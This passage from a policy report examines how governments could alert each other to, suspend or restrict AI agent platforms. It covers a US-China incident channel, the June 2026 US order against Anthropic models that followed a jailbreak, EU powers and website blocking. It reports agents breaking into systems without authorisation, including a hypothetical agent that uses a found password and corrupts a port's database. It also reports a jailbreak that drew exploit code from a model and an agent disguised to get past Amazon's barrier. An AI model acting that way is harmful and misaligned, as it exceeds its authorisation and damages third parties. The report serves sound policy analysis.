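The guidance has no legal force, though a court or an insurer might one day treat it as a description of reasonable care. More immediately, it gives regulators in five countries the same list of questions to ask about a platform, and regulators usually need something like that before they can agree on common standards.

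The United Nations has many more members but no more power over platforms. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others can compare policies. It planned the dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body can give orders to governments or companies. Singapore's idea of a UN convention would need a separate negotiation.

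The United States will press members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies, a White House official said, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami on December 14 and 15. As host, the United States has cut back the agenda and not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to HuffPost Greece's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*. Trump and Xi may meet there again, but early in December Trump said only that China would be represented in some way, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*. The summit looks unlikely to produce a joint decision on AI agents.

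None of these arrangements commits a government to act against an agent platform because another government has done so. Parallel enforcement is therefore an idea that supporters of looser coordination have proposed, but governments have not agreed to it. Even rivals have some basis for such an agreement. According to Global Times, Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation with the United States against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results.

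### An alert, step by step

Suppose a freight broker in Ohio asks an agent on an American hosted service to find out which ships will leave the Chinese port of Ningbo late. The public timetable is down, so the agent uses a password it finds in an old file online to enter the port's scheduling system. It corrupts the database while searching it, and the cranes stop. Six things now have to happen, and the September agreement covers only the fourth, and only on paper.

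1. Somebody has to notice what caused the damage. The port's engineers can see that the intruder came from an American cloud company's addresses, but they can't tell a freight broker from an intelligence service. The platform company could tell if it monitors its agents. Six large US companies have promised to announce by December 31 a process for controls against models entering systems in unexpected ways, under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A small platform that never signed has promised nothing.

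2. The company has to tell the US government. The agreement with China is between governments, so any duty to report would have to come from American law or from the company's own policy. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach almost twelve weeks after it happened. At that pace, the port would have been repaired, and the diplomatic quarrel well under way, before anyone in Washington knew the cause.

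3. American officials have to decide whether this is an incident. The port's losses are large, but nobody has died and the model is an ordinary commercial one. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, EconoTimes reports, which raises a further difficulty: if the American platform runs a Chinese open-weight model, both governments could say that the other should call.

4. Somebody has to send the alert and somebody has to receive it. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed their exchange within consultations on the economy and trade. Finance and trade officials don't normally handle a network attack at three in the morning. Until the governments name an office, as Washington and Moscow did in 1987, officials would probably use an embassy or a military line.

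5. Chinese officials have to believe the message. A government that had attacked the port deliberately would send the same one. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quotes, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The platform's logs would help, because they would show the broker's request and the agent's steps. But American officials might not want to hand over a record of how an American model breaks into a port, and nothing obliges them to. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

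6. Somebody has to stop the agent and deal with the damage. The platform can switch it off within minutes, and would probably want to. Neither government's summary of the agreement mentions a duty to order this, a deadline or compensation for the port. If the broker had used a self-hosted agent, there would be no platform to call, and American officials would first have to find the broker. Chinese investigators who wanted evidence would have to go through mutual legal assistance or a cybercrime convention.

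Governments on friendlier terms would get through the fifth step more easily, but perhaps not the earlier ones. Australia and the United States are close allies, yet news of the Medicare breach reached the Australian government late and through a public inbox. A fixed reporting deadline and a staffed contact point in each country would have solved most of this problem without a treaty or restrictions on any platform.

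### Whether talk restrains anyone

The obvious objection is that talk without enforcement restrains nobody. War on the Rocks, which favours the new channel, concedes that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification and would not hold back AI development in either country. A government can send alerts only when it is convenient. Negotiations can also become an end in themselves, with each summit leaving the details to the next, and the record since September fits that description well. People who think the danger is close see this as a waste of time they don't have. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

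Supporters reply that the channel is meant to keep an accident from turning into a conflict, and that both governments have a reason to use it honestly for that purpose without being forced to. The US government used the hotline in two Middle Eastern wars even though the hotline restrained neither country's arsenal. Shared expectations are also useful when a government breaks them. If two governments normally report serious incidents within a day, a week of silence after a break-in is a warning.

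The channel suits the Ningbo port case, where everyone wants the cranes moving again. It is much weaker when the host government doesn't care what an agent does or profits from it. The channel then gives the victim only a place to complain, which is roughly what Obama had in 2016. It also doesn't help close a dangerous platform, because a government can send a prompt and truthful alert and still leave the service running.

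Governments could add duties later, such as suspending an agent for a few days while both countries examine its logs. That would require far less trust than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. But the hotline's history only partly supports the hope that talking leads to restraint. Between 1963 and 2013, Washington and Moscow widened the range of emergencies they were prepared to discuss, but the limits on their weapons came from separate treaties, which had their own negotiations and means of checking compliance.

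## The case against a joint crackdown

People can accept the whole record of the 2026 break-ins and still oppose giving governments a shared power to switch off agent services. Opponents of a joint crackdown have little else in common. The White House, for example, fears losing a race with China, while some other opponents fear abuse of power by the White House.

### National advantage

President Trump argues that the United States leads in AI and could only lose by accepting limits. In May 2026 he postponed signing an executive order on AI and security because he did not want anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). In the version he signed on June 2, he attributed American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Just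 after Xi's visit in September, he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said the race would have a winner and a loser, and asked why he would want to do anything with China while he was ahead (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

These remarks are about developing AI, but the argument also applies to agent platforms, because a lead in models is worth little if nobody uses them. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the head of the White House's science and technology office called adoption "the critical bottleneck". He said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live abroad. A joint power to suspend platforms would therefore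 give foreign governments a say over a large American export industry. Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He would rather each country regulate particular uses and sectors.

Beijing also rejects a slowdown, but because it suspects the proposal is aimed at China. After Amodei called for one in September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants to withhold advanced chips from China. Chinese officials have also warned against using safety fears to justify unilateral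 trade barriers, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*. They would probably expect a joint list of unsafe platforms to name mostly Chinese ones.

The best reply is that neither government was responding to a proposal about agent platforms. An agent that corrupts a foreign port's database does not advance American leadership, and a two-week suspension of the platform would not interrupt anyone's research. Both governments already restrict AI when their own security is at stake. The United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June, and Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release (Hajdari 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*).

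The United States and China have agreed on an alert channel and, by Bessent's account, on keeping humans in military decisions. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyber security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Such coordination could include a joint response to a break-in. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

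### The wrong target

The same software can book a conference trip or break into a port. For this reason, some critics want the law to punish the harmful act and make whoever ran the agent pay for the damage.

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, responded to Amodei that AI companies should slow down if their models scared them, but stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He wrote that they already had a selfish reason for caution because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Trump has similarly said that the Justice Department and the FBI provide regulation "automatically", according to Mint.

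Liability has advantages over a shutdown. Closing a platform cuts off every user, including the great majority who would never have done harm. A company that expects to pay for damage can check its own logs, then restrict an agent's permissions, require human approval or drop a customer. It also has a reason to keep adjusting as agents improve, without waiting for several governments to amend a list. Liability could also cover internal tests, where the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins began.

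But a victim needs a defendant who has money and is within a court's reach. In the Ningbo example, the port would have to sue the freight broker or the platform company, probably in an American court and long after the cranes stopped. If the broker had used a self-hosted agent, the port would be suing a small business whose assets were far smaller than the port's losses. Criminal law has a different gap, because computer-crime statutes usually require intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told its agent to enter the Medicare portal.

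Australia is considering new liability for developers, so it evidently doubts that existing law is enough. Even a good Australian law would not close the gaps in other countries' laws. Yuri Brisov, a lawyer quoted in Kommersant's *Агентам тестируют границы*, says uneven national rules will always leave room for unauthorised uses. He wants states to reach an understanding, as they did during the Cold War.

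Heavy liability could also make companies less candid. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expected a lawsuit after every disclosure might search less thoroughly. Sergei Zubarev, the founder of Sistemma, told Kommersant that an industry that talks openly about its problems is safer than one that hides them. Governments could discourage candor in the same way by closing platforms that report incidents, so either approach would need some protection for companies that report promptly.

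Sacks's argument is persuasive against closing a whole class of services in advance, but less so against a short suspension after an attack, because awarding damages can't stop an agent that is still running.

### Disarming the defenders

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open models make AI safer because outside researchers can audit them, find vulnerabilities and build defences. According to Hajdari, Huang thinks a world with one dominant model would be extremely fragile. Nvidia designs roughly 90% of the specialised chips used for AI, so Huang also has a commercial interest in many people running models.

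A joint restriction on capable agents would constrain the people who obey it. A hospital's security team and the contractor that tests its network would comply, while a criminal gang with a copy of an open-weight model would keep using it. The hospital would then have to look for holes in its systems with weaker tools than its attackers have. Hugging Face faced a limited version of this problem in July, when proprietary models refused to help it analyse the attack.

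A restriction may also take little away from attackers. The US order in June against Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models, apparently followed a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak (quoted in Masnick 2026, on the technology site Techdirt). The company had an obvious reason to play the matter down, but outsiders could test its claim.

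Governments could answer Huang by exempting defenders. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it first offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations that could use it to patch security holes, and later released Fable 5 to the public with extra guardrails, as Masnick recounts. This gives defenders a head start until someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. That might not take long, since Chinese frontier models perform almost as well as American ones and are available in open versions, according to Hajdari.

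Exemptions also favour organisations that officials have heard of. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of code used in thousands of programs may need a flaw-finding agent as much as a bank does, but is much less likely to get onto an approved list.

The strength of Huang's argument depends on the measure. A ban on publishing capable models would prevent the audits he describes and deprive defenders of tools they can run privately. Suspending one hosted service would harm defenders much less, because they could usually switch to another.

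### Abuse of a shared off switch

Masnick objects to the June order because the government imposed it with "zero due process". The order was also far too broad, because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign customers from American ones and had to shut out both. He argues that since the Supreme Court allowed a ban on TikTok, the US government can ban any technology it wants just by invoking national security. He also notes that the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of a Defense Department contract. The dispute doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but without a hearing the public had no good way to rule it out.

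Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed that the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". The State Department told its diplomats to reply that pausing narrow uses is not a kill switch and that no "magic button" exists, according to The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. In a February criticism of international governance, Kratsios had warned that governments could use safety as a cover for "tyrannical control". His warning applies equally to a national order.

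Sharing the power could make abuse easier, because each government could ask the other to act against people it can't reach itself. Suppose Chinese exiles use an agent on an American platform to translate leaked police files and post them online. Beijing could report this as a serious AI incident and ask for a suspension. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, already counts threats to political security and ideological stability among the risks of AI misuse, according to Vesti.bg. Lawfare reports that Shanghai police questioned a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera for a Halloween parade in 2023. Officials who view dissent this way would probably define "harm" broadly enough to include it.

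Companies could also misuse governments' power to restrict platforms. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company seeks rules that hold back newer rivals. A platform could report a competitor's every fault to get governments to restrict that competitor.

Open-source developers would have trouble complying even if everyone acted honestly. Under the voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump in September, each company is to have internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A programmer who publishes free agent software has no board and probably can't pay an auditor. She also can't log what strangers do with her code or switch off their copies. A licence that demanded these things would in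 practice forbid her to publish. Prosecution is a real threat, since American prosecutors charged a developer of Tornado Cash, a program for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, over criminals' use of it.

Supporters of joint action can answer that governments already use this power on their own. An agreement could require published reasons, a hearing and an end date, none of which Anthropic's customers could count on in June. It could also let the host country refuse a request that concerns speech. This is a good answer if the agreement replaces unilateral orders, but Masnick's objection becomes stronger if each government keeps its old powers and gains a new one. Court review might also protect less than hoped, since Masnick says American judges defer heavily when the government invokes national security.

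### What a narrower measure would satisfy

Many of these objections concern the breadth of a crackdown, and a narrower agreement could meet them. For instance, several governments might agree that when agents on a hosted service do serious harm in one member state, the host country will suspend the service for up to 14 days. A court in the host country would have to approve any extension. Vetted security teams would keep their access, and people who only publish code would have no duties under the agreement.

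Much would depend on the threshold for harm. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a notification between Washington and Beijing. Kyle Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital (VOA). The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold makes sense for an alert, which places little burden on the recipient, but a suspension interrupts other people's work, so Chan's higher threshold suits it better.

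This design would answer most of Sacks's and Huang's objections, as well as Masnick's complaint about due process. It would do less to address Grudler's concern that Europe depends on services another government can cut off. Kratsios rejects global governance outright, though Helberg might not object to an agreement that creates no new international body. Beijing would still object to outside limits on its developers. People who fear for dissidents may also oppose any power shared with China, because a host government under diplomatic pressure could approve a bad request.

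None of the evidence in the table would oblige anyone to change position, but it bears on the factual claims behind each objection.

| Who objects | Evidence that should count with them |
|---|---|
| Trump administration | Agents do more damage to American networks than suspensions would cost American companies, and China carries out the same orders |
| Beijing | The United States suspends its own platforms at China's request, on the same terms it asks of China |
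| Sacks | Victims of a major attack cannot recover their losses from anyone |
| Huang | Attackers gain more from capable open models than defenders do, or vetted access lets defenders repair flaws just as fast |
| Masnick | Courts quickly overturn unjustified suspensions, and governments give up their unilateral powers |

Governments could collect some of this evidence before they agree to anything. They could measure how quickly vetted and unvetted teams repair flaws, and publish the reasons for orders they have already issued. Evidence on liability will probably have to wait for a large loss and a lawsuit. Rugaber and colleagues report that the accord Trump signed in September acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. But those steps are about how American companies supervise themselves, and a president could write all of them into law without giving any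 foreign government a say.

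## Can a government stop an agent service? The national cases

A foreign government's say matters only if the host government can keep its promises. The best evidence that it can is from June 2026, when the United States made Anthropic take its two newest models offline in a single evening. The order named models rather than agent platforms, but any agent that depended on those models also lost access to them.

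### One Friday in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported this to the company. The same day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with the White House about another matter. Officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed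 AI* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ. Officials say they spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on Politico. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further explanation. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have raised the jailbreak on Thursday without mentioning a deadline.

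Anthropic let the 90 minutes pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

Anthropic complied less than five hours after the letter arrived, and the government did not need a court or the police. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The threat was enough because Anthropic is an American company that ran the models itself and was willing to obey.

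### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter under American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use one to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that these letters, unlike licence decisions, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This partly explains how quickly Lutnick could act.

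Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that the two models posed such a risk, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But his order covered all foreign persons worldwide, including Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown could find no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

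It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. When somebody in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on a server, typically in the United States, and only the answer crosses the border. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but this still requires a release of technology. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

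The Commerce Department's best argument is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access might then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. Export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the definition of deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers shouldn't count as a release just because a rival could use them for distillation.

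Others raised the same doubts while the models were offline. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for a court to block.

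So a government can close a hosted service quickly on weak legal authority, at least for a few weeks. But other states would take a risk by relying on such an order in a joint suspension, because a judge might overturn it just as they were carrying out their own orders.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Axios, Anthropic was already keeping its best models from countries that Washington regards as adversaries. A company can roughly block a country by checking where connections come from, but this doesn't show a user's nationality. A Canadian engineer in Ohio and her American colleague may share an internet address and a company account. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real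 time, the company shut everyone out.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a total shutdown may have helped Anthropic politically as well. It gave American customers a reason to complain. But the technical explanation is plausible. With a few months to prepare, Anthropic could have asked customers for identity documents, as banks do, though many would have resented it.

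Many customers use Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, or a product with the model built in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned them in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the controls could apply to requests from internal tools and autonomous agents as well as to people logging in. The firm advised companies to look for software that automatically switches to the newest model and for suppliers that might still be sending requests to a suspended one.

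If a travel platform had been using Fable 5 to make bookings, the bookings would have started failing on Friday night. Its engineers could then have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed available, by changing a setting, and most bookings would have worked again. The order made some agents less capable for a while but didn't close any agent platform. To stop the agents, the government would have had to order the platform to shut down or order every model developer to refuse its requests.

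Access through cloud providers also took longer to restore. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1. A day later, Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) reported that the other companies' clouds were still being reconnected, and Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) found AWS working to return the model to Bedrock, its service for renting models. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that access followed soon after. So a two-week suspension would last somewhat longer for customers who buy through an intermediary.

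### Eighteen days of negotiation

Amodei spent the weekend on the phone with officials, and by Sunday some of Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. They met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. The talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. Herrera and Nolan write that the government reportedly wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with present methods. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. By Thursday, June 18, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal.

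The government made its first concession on June 26, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick removed the licence requirement by letter for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5, to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This order is understandable, because the government could check a short list of Mythos users but not the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable.

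On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

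Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He gave no criteria and offered no hearing or appeal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate before a release. Trump's executive order of June 2 had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, yet one person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had approved. Once a government has closed one service, it may not need to close another, because other companies will ask permission first.

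### Did the shutdown keep anything from attackers?

Anthropic mainly objected that the Amazon researchers had found nothing special. In its own tests, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities: Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. These are a company's tests of its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, agreed that the response was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask.

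Anthropic argued that developers could hardly release new models if a government ordered a recall over every such finding. The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe models if a statute set out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two rules a government might use to restrict AI models. Under an incremental-risk rule, it restricts a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that other tools don't. Under a capability rule, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic's defence assumes the incremental-risk rule. Hoefer considers the capability rule more defensible than its critics admit, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. The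 capability rule is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do.

The administration didn't commit to either. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos, which sounds like the incremental rule. But the evidence that prompted the order concerned something weaker models could do. When asked in Congress about reports of Jassy's warning, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks.

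Concern about who was using Mythos may have been another reason for the shutdown. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. They also cite a source close to Anthropic who said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when asked. The shutdown achieved very little as a response to the jailbreak alone, but if officials were worried about who was using Mythos, it did at least keep those users from accessing it for a time.

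### When a government bans software from its own offices

China's restrictions on OpenClaw were much narrower. In March 2026 the authorities told government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, not to install the program on office computers. Some employees who already had it were told to report it for a security check. The apparent concern was that an agent with access to a bank clerk's files and email could leak or delete them.

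Private users could keep their copies. Some local governments were encouraging companies to build on OpenClaw, and Shenzhen's Longgang district offered subsidies. Guidelines on agents followed in May. Beijing evidently wanted the industry to grow while keeping the software away from state secrets. Exempting private users was also realistic, because the government can instruct a state bank's technology department but couldn't find every copy of a free program on private computers. Trying to do so would also have annoyed many developers.

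The US order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies works the same way. An agency can delete the Chinese company's app from its devices and block the website on its network. The order doesn't apply to a civil servant's own phone at home, or to a private company running DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers.

Bans of this kind are the easiest for several governments to adopt together, because each acts as an employer and needs no power over the public. They protect official data quite well, but they would not protect the port of Ningbo, because the freight broker whose agent stopped the port's cranes doesn't work for any government.

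### Closing one country's market

Italy showed in 2023 that a national regulator can make a foreign company withdraw a service. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting the data used to train ChatGPT, gave people too little information and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on April 28, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data.

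The Italian authority got its changes in about four weeks without affecting anyone in France. OpenAI could limit the shutdown to Italy because the order depended on people's location, which an internet address roughly shows. The American order of 2026 depended instead on who they were. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. That mattered little when the aim was to make OpenAI follow privacy law, but it would matter more if the aim were to stop a dangerous agent, since the people most determined to misuse it would also be the most willing to spend a few euros on a VPN.

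The European Union now has a power designed for AI. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. A developer that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, but it appears not to have used the power to withdraw a model so far.

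A withdrawal would cover all 27 member states at once, so the EU can already carry out something close to a joint crackdown within its own borders. It would probably be slow, because the Commission has to build a case before it acts. The procedure suits a persistently unsafe model better than an agent that is already inside a hospital's network. The power also applies to models, while an agent platform that uses another company's model comes under different parts of the Act, which national authorities mostly enforce. A recall would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

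### The bill Anthropic proposed

After the June order, Anthropic took a draft law to Congress, which Politico reported on October 16. It would let the government block a model's release or use, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of serious harm, defined as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

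Under the draft bill Anthropic has pitched, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to give the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). Independent evaluators registered with the department would examine developers and their models periodically, and would have to report any imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours of finding it. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

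Anthropic first published these ideas in a framework in June. That version covered a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Most small agent platforms would be exempt, as would the volunteers who write free agent software.

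On the public evidence, the June order would have failed this test easily. A few minor vulnerabilities that cheaper models can also find don't amount to a billion dollars in damage. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins didn't cause that much damage either, and Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading companies have disclosed did. The test covers future damage, however, so the department could argue that a model that has escaped once may do far worse next time. A judge would then have to decide what counts as imminent. The internet takeover that Amodei fears would certainly exceed the damage threshold, but it could be a year away, and a judge might not consider that imminent.

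Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own models hard to suspend. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the June letter's legal basis very shaky, found the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House. I think requiring a judge is sensible, but the damage threshold seems too high for agents, because the government could not suspend one that was steadily breaking into mid-sized companies.

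The bill would also limit what the United States could offer other countries. A president couldn't promise China or Australia that a model would be suspended within hours, because a court would make that decision. It is unclear whether deaths or losses abroad would count towards the threshold. If they didn't, the bill would not help foreign victims such as the port of Ningbo.

### Websites that turn agents away

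Besides governments, individual websites can stop an agent by refusing it access. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages automated visitors may open, but obeying it is voluntary. Sites can also block the addresses of known data centres, set puzzles that are hard for software, or ban agents in their terms of use.

These methods work badly against an agent that operates the user's own browser. It connects from the user's home IP address, already logged in, and looks much like a person clicking. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent of this kind, built into the Comet browser, that shops on Amazon through customers' accounts. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser and, when Amazon put up a technical barrier, released an update within a day to get around it.

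Perplexity replied that the agent acts for a customer who is entitled to shop there. Amazon relied partly on the main American computer-crime statute, which forbids unauthorised access to computers, so the case depends largely on whether the customer's permission is enough without Amazon's. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Comet probably had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stay out of the accounts for the time being. An appeals court soon put her order on hold.

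Amazon has a commercial reason to keep rival shopping agents out, since it has its own. But if courts accept its argument, every bank, airline and port will have a legal basis for excluding agents without waiting for a government. A court order against Perplexity, however, covers only that company's agent on Amazon's website. To stop an agent built from free software, Amazon would have to find and sue each user.

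### The cases compared

| Case | Target | Legal tool | Speed | Reach | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control letter to one company | Under five hours | Foreigners on paper, everyone in practice | Other models with the ability in dispute |
| China, March 2026 | OpenClaw | Instructions to state bodies | Depended on each office's checks | Computers at state agencies, companies and banks | Private users, some of them subsidised |
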